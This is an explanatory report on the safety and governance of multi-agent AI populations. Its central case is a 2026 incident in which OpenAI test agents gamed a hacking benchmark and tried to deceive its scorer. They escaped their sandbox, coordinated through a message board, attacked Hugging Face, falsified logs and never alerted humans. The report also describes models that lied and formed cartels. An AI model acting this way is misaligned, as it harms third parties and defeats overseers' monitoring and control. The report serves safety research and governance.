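# Testing, Securing and Governing Self-Organising Populations of AI Agents: What Exists and What Is Missing

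## What an agent population is, and why testing agents one at a time may not be enough

An AI agent is a language model running in a software loop in which it plans, acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line, observes the result and repeats. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, list an agent's parts as a model that reasons, channels that bring in information, tools that act on the world and a memory that persists between interactions. However, a Brookings workshop brief, *How can we best evaluate agentic AI*, reports that there is no consensus on what "agentic AI" is. An operator can filter a chatbot's harmful text before anyone reads it, but a filter can't undo an action that an agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

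An agent population is a set of agents that share an environment and can affect one another, even if nobody intended them to. The environment might be a code repository, a marketplace or a message board. Populations can include thousands of agents, but problems can start with far fewer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines failures that arise between two or more agents. A population is self-organising when its members form roles, channels, norms or plans through interaction, without a person or program assigning them. For example, coding agents are self-organising if they decide among themselves who reviews whose code, but not if a company assigns those roles.

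The behaviour of agents and groups also changes over time through memory, interaction, new tools or model updates. This change is called drift. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes accumulating memories, outdated goals and a gradual weakening of safety limits that is hard to trace to any single step. Because of drift, a test result describes only how an agent behaved when it was tested.

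An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) also uses this term. A company that runs a thousand agents for itself can, in principle, read every log, change every instruction and switch off the whole fleet. Nobody has that power in a multi-principal population, where agents act for different principals. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, was alarmed by the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but the agents in that incident belonged to a single fleet. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a harder problem when agents with different owners routinely bargain with one another. Thousands of deals produce going prices and standard terms that nobody authorised, even though the owners authorised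 each deal.

### The claim, and the three claims inside it

Several researchers and funders say that the means to deal with such populations do not yet exist. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* announced a research funding call on 11 June 2026. It says that new collective behaviours and capabilities can emerge suddenly when large groups of agents interact, and that "we lack the tools to predict, measure and monitor these transitions". The Cooperative AI Foundation, which also published the report by Hammond and colleagues, says in its *New Memo* of 2 September 2026 that current governance and risk management frameworks cannot cope with the risks that arise between systems built and run by different parties.

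Both organisations back that funding call, and funders are unlikely to dwell on tools that already work when they are asking for proposals. Their claim is therefore worth checking, though this is no reason to dismiss it. It combines three things that are easier to check separately.

The testing claim is that nobody can reliably find out how a population will behave, before or during deployment. The security claim is that nobody can reliably stop a hostile or compromised agent from spreading harm through a population, or contain that harm. The governance claim is that no adequate rules settle who is responsible for what a population does and who may intervene. Any one of these claims could be true while the other two are false. For example, a laboratory might forecast a population's behaviour very well but have no authority over agents that belong to someone else. Liability law can also make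 an owner pay for damage that nobody foresaw in testing.

The testing claim is too strong if taken literally. Li and colleagues catalogued 40 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for agent safety and found nine that mainly concern multi-agent risk, more than for any of their other nine risk categories. The nine cover risks including collusion, leaks of private data and the spread of bad conduct from a compromised agent, but all of them run in sandboxes with restricted tools. Li and colleagues found no benchmark that tests multi-agent systems in real use for cascading failures between agents, or for risky coordination that builds up over a long period. A more defensible claim is that existing benchmarks don't test groups of agents in realistic enough conditions or for long enough.

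The funding call's wording on security is more modest than its headline. Google DeepMind asks researchers to stress-test protocols for identity, reputation and commitment, which implies that such protocols exist but that there is little evidence of how they hold up under attack. On governance, Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, an interview with the philosopher Christian List, describe a legal difficulty, which is that laws and norms deal with individuals or organisations, and a large group of agents is not obviously either. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), governance depends partly on testing, since regulators would first need evaluations that show what groups of agents can do. The three claims are separable, but progress on one may depend on progress on another.

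### Why safe agents need not make a safe group

Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, say that testing agents one at a time gives false assurance that a group of them is safe. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which studies how AI safety and AI ethics research engage with each other, found only six papers that connected the two fields on this question, the fewest for any theme.

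The inference fails most simply when agents combine what they can do. Suppose one agent may read customer records but cannot send anything outside the company, while another may send mail outside but cannot read the records. Each passes a test for leaking data, but if they can exchange messages, the pair can leak the records. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves more generally that two agents that are each unable to reach a forbidden capability can reach it together when some capability requires two others at once. The smallest case needs three capabilities (here reading, sending and leaking) and one such joint requirement. The theorem also shows that separate tests are enough for this kind of harm if each capability follows from a single other one, because a pair of agents can then reach only what one of them could already reach alone.

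In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) take seriously the possibility that human-level general ability will first appear in a group of narrower agents with complementary skills. A safety regime triggered only when a single model crosses a capability threshold would then miss it.

Agents can also fail together even when each follows a sound rule. Hammond and colleagues trained one GPT-3.5 model on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which they describe as telling drivers to pull left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Testing each specialised model against its own rules would not have revealed the problem. GPT-3.5 is many generations old, and Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer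 as agents get better at communicating, but stronger models could still fail this way if their rules conflict.

Some properties belong only to the group. Baronchelli reports an experiment in which language-model agents met in pairs and earned a reward for choosing the same name as their partner. The populations settled on shared names, and a population could develop a strong preference for one name even when no agent showed that preference individually. Testing each agent separately could therefore miss the preference. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) sorts such effects by scale: drift in local exchanges, coalitions and polarisation in groups, and cascades across a whole population.

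Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue that a population may get worse without any defect in the agents that began by behaving well, because restraint puts agents at a disadvantage when others do not share it. In their illustration, a hundred fishing boats hear a warning that whales are near. Ninety turn back, and the other ten carry on and come home with a catch, so fewer may turn back next time. Bariach and Law use the term "unruly swarms" for populations whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody can predict by aligning agents individually. The boats are a parable rather than evidence, and they grant that safer agents are likely to make their environment safer.

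### One agent in a hundred

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Granovetter (1978), shows that two groups can behave very differently even when their members are nearly the same. Its example is a crowd that might riot, but the same arithmetic applies to agents that might, say, take a forbidden shortcut. Suppose each of 100 agents has a threshold, meaning the number of others that must already be acting before it joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one agent at each. The agent with threshold 0 acts first, and the agent with threshold 1 then joins in. With two agents acting, the agent with threshold 2 joins, and so on until all 100 act.

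If the agent with threshold 1 is replaced by one with threshold 2, the first agent still acts, but no one else joins, because every remaining agent needs at least two others to act first. The final count is one, even though the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

The general rule is short. Let F(n) be the number of agents with a threshold of n or lower, and r(t) the number acting at step t. Then

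r(t+1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops at the first count for which F(r) = r. In the original group F(0) = 1, F(1) = 2, F(2) = 3 and so on, so the count of willing agents always stays one ahead of the count of active ones. In the altered group F(1) = 1, and everything halts there.

An evaluator who tests each agent alone would find that one in a hundred takes the shortcut in both groups, although when the agents act together, all 100 take it in one group and only 1 does in the other. The evaluator could instead show each agent a scripted number of others already taking the shortcut, raise that number step by step, and note when the agent joins. This would recover every agent's threshold, and therefore F and the outcome. Testing agents one at a time can still work if the test includes the influence of others and the evaluator reports more than the average.

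It works only under the example's assumptions. The agents face a yes-or-no choice, all of them see all the others, their thresholds stay fixed, none of them stops after starting, and each acts exactly when its threshold is met. Drift changes the thresholds, and limited connections prevent agents from seeing all the others. If the agent with threshold 1 cannot see the agent with threshold 0, the original cascade stops after the first agent acts. Granovetter noted that when an outcome is unstable, the pattern of ties can matter more than individual preferences.

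The last assumption matters most for language models, which usually choose with some randomness. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people in the model stop as well as start, and replaced the fixed trigger with a probability of acting,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))),

where T is the threshold and L the share of the group already acting, both in per cent, and m sets how sharply an individual responds. At m = 0.2 individuals deviate from the fixed rule about 3 per cent of the time on average. That small amount of noise made most of the unpredictability disappear, because a chance act can carry the group across a gap. Granovetter's knife-edge therefore probably overstates how much the replacement of one real agent would matter.

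Macy and Evtushenko found that noise can also lead a group to start acting when none of its members is willing to go first, and that such effects grow with the size of the group. By their formula, at m = 0.2, an agent with a threshold of 20 per cent acts a little under 2 per cent of the time when no other agent has acted. A short test of one such agent could easily miss this, but among a thousand of them, about 18 would act at the first step.

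Testing agents individually is enough when they cannot affect one another, because total harm is then the sum of the separate harms. It is nearly enough when evaluators measure how each agent responds to the full range of other agents' conduct, know which agents are connected, and repeat the measurements often enough to catch drift. It is also enough for any one kind of misconduct if every agent refuses to take part however many others do, because then no pattern of connections can start a cascade. This last case counts against the strongest version of the group-first view. *Position* (2026) calls the pattern of interaction the primary determinant of safety, and shows that the order in which models speak can change a system's output dramatically and that early judgements spread whether or not they are correct. But for cascades of misconduct, firm individual refusal would matter at least as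 much as the pattern of interaction. Refusal would not help with the two driving models, because neither had anything to refuse.

### How groups fail

Hammond and colleagues sort group failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone outside the group wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination is the failure of agents with the same goal to act together, as in the driving experiment. Conflict is any outcome in which agents have different goals and at least one could have done better without any other doing worse. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which 15 language models managed shared fisheries, pastures and pollution; even the most advanced models prevented collapse in only 54 per cent of cases. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, above all in markets. Baronchelli cites work in which pricing agents built on language models charged more than competition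 would allow, without being told to. In the same work, small changes to harmless-looking wording altered how far prices rose.

Hammond and colleagues expect more capable models to miscoordinate less. But conflict and collusion could get worse as models improve, because these problems come from what the agents are trying to achieve.

Seven risk factors can bring these failures about. The examples come from their case studies.

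| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Private knowledge leads to deception or failed bargains | Agents that learn to manipulate financial markets |
| Network effects | Small changes in members or links alter the whole group | Falsehoods that pass along a chain of models |
| Selection pressures | Training and competition favour undesirable behaviour | Cooperation that fails to evolve among language-model agents |
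| Destabilising dynamics | Systems that adapt to one another create feedback loops | The stock market "Flash Crash" of 2010 |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make credible promises, or make rigid and dangerous ones | Automated military deterrents |
| Emergent agency | Harmless parts combine into new goals or abilities | Several safe models that together get round safeguards |
| Multi-agent security | Groups open new routes of attack | A malicious input that spreads from agent to agent |

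The factors overlap, and Hammond and colleagues do not present the list as complete. They also do not rank the dangers by likelihood. They want new evaluations partly to find out how likely and how severe these dangers are.

### Five things someone should be able to do

*Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo that the Cooperative AI Foundation announced in September 2026, presents the problem as a list of tasks. The memo grew out of a workshop that the foundation held with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, at a conference in Paris. According to *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), the foundation's seminar on the memo, 40 experts in policy, law, ethics and technical research attended the workshop.

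Identifying means linking an agent to a responsible party through standard agent IDs (verifiable identifiers) and registries of models. This allows attribution, which means establishing which agent did something and who answers for it. Evaluating means testing how agents behave among other systems, including hostile ones. Monitoring means watching a population continuously and containing trouble automatically, since agents act faster than human supervisors can. Reporting means sharing news of incidents before they grow into wider failures. Incentivising means using liability, insurance and purchasing standards to make good conduct pay, which it did not for the fishing boats.

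Evaluation mainly addresses the testing claim, monitoring the security claim, and reporting and incentives the governance claim. Identification supports all of them, because people cannot report, insure or sue an agent that they cannot trace to an owner. The five functions are also a fair way to assess existing systems, provided that each assessment states how many agents the system covers and who owns them. For example, a monitor that works for a thousand agents owned by one company may be useless for a thousand agents that each have a different principal.

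## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. No person directed the attack. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. All of them belonged to OpenAI, so monitoring should have been far easier than in a population whose agents belong to different parties. But OpenAI did not discover its agents' role until four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

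Most of the public evidence comes from two reports dated 26 August 2026. OpenAI's technical report covers the incident and the company's response. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

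### How separate agents became a group

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a weakness in a program into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access but could fetch software packages from a shared store that OpenAI hosted. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 95 per cent of those in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with some of its safeguards switched off.

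On 8 July an agent that had judged its task impossible noticed other agents using the package store and left a request for help there. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Many of the agents were looking for a way to pass without solving their tasks. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They held back from submitting it because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive one, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

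In its disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, though the difference is partly one of emphasis. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI classifier labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels carefully, but if they are roughly right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

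### Division of labour and rules

About ten hours after the first message, the agent that had started the board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Other agents took over directing the Hugging Face attack on 11 July and sorted participants into specialised "lanes".

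The agents also made rules for sharing resources. They used the words HOLD, STOP and VETO as commands and named an "owner" for some shared files. In one case, a shared file vanished while its owner was unresponsive. A teammate looked up how the group had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, allowed time for a veto and then restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. The rules worked less well when another agent proposed a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came.

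On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages that day. A signature could show that two messages came from the same sender but, unlike an agent ID, it did not link the sender to a responsible party. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

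Some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the group. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little computing budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably end their attempts. Several of these volunteers crashed. One agent that still had a large budget also agreed, reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" because it had seen a forbidden answer.

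Morris argues that these agents formed a tribe rather than a swarm. Members of a swarm, such as birds in a flock, react to their neighbours without leaders or a shared script. People in groups also copy their peers, emulate prestigious members and maintain traditions, and Morris credits these habits with the growth of human culture. Morris sees the same habits in the agents' commands, sacrifices and identity badges, and considers a tribe a much more powerful form of collective intelligence than a swarm.

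Some of the evidence fits the comparison with a tribe. Agents set up mailboxes on the board, for example, and one agent inspected another's mailbox and copied the idea within minutes. But two agents had already invented mailboxes, apparently independently. Wijk and colleagues also noticed that agents often understood cryptic messages at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks. Such agents can arrive at the same convention without learning it from one another. Activity fell sharply after the leading coordinators stopped running early on 12 July, as it might in a tribe that had lost its leaders, but a large share of the other agents stopped at the same moment, so losing the leaders may not explain the drop. If leaders and customs held the group together, a monitor should look for them, but if similarity mattered more, a fresh batch of the same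 model could rebuild the group without any surviving members.

### Why so many joined and none reported it

Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them took part. Participation rose rapidly from about 20 per cent after an agent confirmed that a way into Hugging Face worked. This resembles the threshold cascades that Granovetter described, but hundreds of agents may simply have reacted to the same news. Only controlled experiments on how misconduct spreads could distinguish between the two explanations.

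Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it regarded this as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access).

No agent told a human what was happening. An AI search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered doing so. Some of them noted that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it, and none looked for a way. A channel for agents to report one another might be easy to add, but it probably would not have been enough by itself, because so few agents considered raising an alarm.

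### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI gives enough dates in its technical report to compare what the agents did with what the company noticed.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What the companies noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file | OpenAI reports no response at the time |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission, partly with information from such notes | Around this time, an internal team at OpenAI saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
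| 27 June | Agents scanned OpenAI's research network | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents using a message board, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic brought down the package store | Responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the store, and shut it down |
| 6–7 July | | OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the messages, and resumed testing |
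| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and started a new board | OpenAI reports no response at the time |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | Agents took control of parts of OpenAI's research systems | A security tool raised an alert, and OpenAI began to stop the tests |
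| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

Almost eight weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and the alert of 19 July. By 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, responders knew that agents in supposedly separate tests were sharing a message board and using the package store to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats this as a warning that the company failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

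In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post accompanying the report, OpenAI explains that the leaders of the July response did not know about the board or grasp its significance. An internal team had seen the board in May and responders had identified it in June, but the information had not reached those leaders. The post's timeline omits the 27 June alert, which makes the lapse look smaller than it does in the technical report.

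Those leaders treated the July outage as a software problem. Their teams removed a shared credential, blocked the flaw that the agents had used and reported it to JFrog, the software's maker. This would have been a sensible response to an outside intruder with one way in. But the research model behind most of the July activity had been in training while the first message board was running, and rebuilding the store erased the messages without undoing what the model had learned. Its agents found a new way to leave notes within a day of the restart. OpenAI later found that serious forms of unauthorised communication had increased sharply during one of that model's training runs.

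The alerts also concerned symptoms that security teams already knew how to classify: a network scan, an outage and unusual use of credentials. None of them measured a property of the population, such as how many separate test runs were exchanging information. OpenAI describes no alert set off by the attack on Hugging Face itself. The alert of 19 July came from the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI says this activity played no part in the attack.

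Attribution depended on the two companies comparing evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package store during its own investigation.

By then the agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI they had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. Switching everything off took time even for a single owner. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. On 29 July, nine days after containment began, the company was still shutting down another version of a model from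 the same family.

OpenAI admitted its role quickly but took longer to explain it. It told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and the public a day later. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack. OpenAI published its technical report 36 days after its first disclosure.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI names four patterns that contributed to the agents' conduct: reward hacking (scoring well in a way the task's designers did not intend), persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents.

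The strongest figures concern impossible tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22 per cent. These 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Some of the 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved may be solvable. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of all the tasks, or about 270 to 360, cannot be solved in the intended way. Since that is more than 198, either the estimate is too high or models had passed some of the impossible tasks by another route, which OpenAI's scorer would not have detected.

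Agents also joined the board more often when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. OpenAI gave some agents reasoning budgets far larger than those in its public products, which left those with hopeless tasks plenty of time to look for other ways to pass.

Training had rewarded similar conduct. In one exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got hold of the original, copied it and earned a reward. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings in this way more often over the course of a training run that contributed to the research model. The company also trains models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool, and believes the models carried this habit over to settings where the tool was switched off.

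On the board, that habit made agents receptive to one another's goals. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

These causes are plausible, but the published figures are not enough to tell how much each one mattered. For example, Wijk and colleagues had 1,074 transcripts from research-model agents that had used the main board and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI redacted some of the numbers on how many agents it launched and how long they could run, so readers cannot tell how much more prone the research model was to join.

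### Would the production safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI stresses that the agents ran without the protections it applies to its products, and says those protections would have detected the conduct as unsafe. OpenAI makes four claims, which deserve different amounts of confidence.

OpenAI's first claim is that its cybersecurity filters would have flagged the agents' answers. This is plausible, and Wijk and colleagues also think the filters would probably have blocked many of the actions. But the filters respond to dangerous hacking in general, and ExploitGym consists of hacking tasks, so they would have flagged an honest attempt too. That is why OpenAI switches them off for such tests. The claim is therefore little evidence that OpenAI could detect agents forming a group around a task that its filters allow.

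OpenAI also reports that its production instructions and software cut the tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym to less than 1 per cent of the original level. It calls these experiments preliminary and does not say whether they included a message board used by other agents. If the reduction held for each agent separately, 700 attackers would become fewer than seven. That might be too few to sustain a large attack, but a single agent found both the first working credentials for Hugging Face and the first way into its servers.

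The third safeguard is a second model that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out. OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. OpenAI doesn't give a false alarm rate, so it is hard to know whether staff could have acted on the warnings.

OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But after the incident, OpenAI used hindsight to make its reviews better at finding this type of behaviour, so the incident is not a fair test of how well the system would catch something new. An alert also might not have been enough, since responders received one on 27 June and let the test continue.

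The evidence also conflicts on whether the records that such monitors read have been manipulated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of agents' actions affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave them. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests, and OpenAI's monitors may use other logs. Even so, the finding is a reason to check that records are intact before trusting a monitor that depends on them.

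Outsiders have not settled whether OpenAI's safeguards work. The agreement with OpenAI excluded that question from Wijk and colleagues' investigation. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and could not run the research model. An independent team could test OpenAI's claims about its safeguards by running comparable groups of agents with the safeguards on, including groups that misbehave in ways OpenAI has not seen.

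### The outside investigation as an institution

OpenAI invited three people to investigate and gave them six days on site over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits, which the team used at an estimated cost of $400,000. The team interviewed staff and received raw transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues consider this access an excellent precedent, and much of what the public knows about how the agents worked as a group comes from it.

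Wijk and colleagues had planned a single two-day visit. They started with about 80 transcripts, received about 200 more, and got the full contents of the message board late on the last day. On the second visit they found that their transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity, roughly 30 per cent by OpenAI's estimate. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set for the third visit. To test this set, they chose 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its sender. They succeeded, or very probably succeeded, in 99 cases. They learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified some records, so an investigation that ended on schedule would have missed one of its most important findings.

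The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked to add, and to events between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned remedies. The best outside evidence is therefore about the agents, and the account of who at OpenAI saw which warning comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Hugging Face offers some independent evidence, though it could not see what OpenAI's staff knew in May or June. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew of its own role, and published a detailed technical account on 29 July.

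OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the team's report. The investigators kept the right to describe the general scope and terms of their work, and they say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The company allowed 30 direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning in the public version, while the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions in drafting and negotiating the text. They stand by their findings, but an investigator with a legal right of access would have had less reason to worry.

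The amount of data also weakened the investigation. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process), so the team left most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The AI analysts produced more than a thousand pages, invented some findings and missed others. They often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and the team could not rule out that the analysts had deliberately misled it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that one researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation". Wijk and colleagues say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

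Some of the findings are therefore firmer than others. The number of messages comes from the board itself, and the investigators could check individual quotations. The findings about the agents' motives, the number that joined the attack and the near-absence of attempts to alert humans depend more on AI classification. Wijk and colleagues could also trace messages to their senders because OpenAI held both the board and the transcripts. If the 1,200 agents had belonged to 1,200 principals, the investigators would have needed each principal to grant them access.

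An official inquiry may look further into what OpenAI's staff knew. Axios reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and that other states had asked it to preserve documents.

### What OpenAI changed and what the incident may teach

OpenAI first responded by slowing down. In August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks. The Stack reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold at that point. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main document on dangerous capabilities. Both the incident and the expected hacking ability of Astra, OpenAI's next model, prompted these steps.

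The technical report also lists stricter network isolation and a plan to monitor the reasoning of all models that have access to tools. The most relevant change is that OpenAI now expects the safety, security and research teams to pause an activity when they receive a serious alert, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the on-call staff of 27 June would have needed a firm reason to let the test continue. OpenAI is also writing escalation criteria that include unauthorised coordination between agents or test runs, so that responders no longer have to classify it as a network fault or a stolen credential. Several other measures, including a tool to stop tests company-wide, were still in development in August.

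OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and attributes it to a rare combination of events, but other cases make it look less rare. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. Anderson draws four lessons from these incidents.

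Safety often fails to carry over from individual agents to groups. Agents justified the attack by pointing to their peers and used methods that others had shared. However, Anderson notes that agents seem to have found the board mostly when they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have attracted badly behaved agents as well as influencing them. It is unclear how much working together improved the agents' abilities. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones beyond any single agent, but Anthropic found that coordinated agents discovered about as many software vulnerabilities as independent ones for the same amount of computation. Anderson expects coordination to help more in a real attack, where speed and combinations of weaknesses matter.

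Developers rarely test for this. Anderson found only two examples of multi-agent evaluation in the documents that companies publish with new models: some basic tests of Anthropic's Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. Developers therefore do not appear to use multi-agent tests routinely before a release, although Li and colleagues' nine benchmarks exist.

Another lesson is that copies of a model can fail together when they encounter the same situation, even if they have no lasting hidden goal. Anderson therefore recommends that the model monitoring a group differ from the models in it, and ideally come from another family. The outside investigation did not follow this recommendation, because it used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse a group that included GPT-5.6 Sol agents.

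Anderson's prediction that rogue groups will tend towards more ambitious goals has weaker support. Anderson argues that agents with larger aims have more reason to recruit others, and that groups that survive removal attempts will be the more persistent ones. Anderson calls the evidence from this incident mixed, since the group remained focused on passing a test. However, OpenAI observed that some agents stopped pursuing their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group. The return of the message board is also poor evidence that a persistent group survived, because the July agents could not read the erased messages. Any continuity probably came from the model's training.

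The last lesson is that fixing one problem may cause another. OpenAI wants to train agents to resist messages that arrive through unverified channels, which might have stopped the hesitant agent from obeying a stranger's deadline. But Anderson recounts that when Anthropic trained Claude models to withstand hostile agents, the models lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena. Anthropic attributed the behaviour partly to this training and partly to training in business tasks, and it disappeared when Anthropic removed both. Developers who make agents less obedient to one another therefore also need to test whether they have made them more hostile.

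## Moltbook: a network of agents with many owners

The agents in the July incident had one owner, whereas those on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, have thousands. Moltbook works much like the discussion site Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called "submolts", comment and vote, while people may only read. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes it as the largest lasting agents-only society open to the public. That makes it the obvious place to study a multi-principal population, but researchers struggle to tell whether an agent or a person decided to write a given post.

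### How agents join and what they remember

An agent registers to get an API key, which works as a password for software. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes a link to a human operator as optional, but Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) report in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* that a person must claim each agent through an account on X. Both are probably right, because many agents probably register but are never claimed. In early June the site listed about 2.9 million registered agents, of which only about 207,000 were "human-verified".

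Agents on Moltbook read a feed, post, comment, follow one another and exchange private messages (*How Agents Represent Humans*, 2026). Many run on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model of the owner's choice to tools, files and messaging services. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) explains how OpenClaw works. OpenClaw wakes the agent with a "heartbeat", by default every 30 minutes. At every turn, it gives the model text files that hold the agent's personality and standing instructions. Other files hold a daily log and longer-term notes, which the agent can search. The agent can rewrite all of these files, including its own instructions, so a post it reads on Moltbook can change how it later behaves elsewhere.

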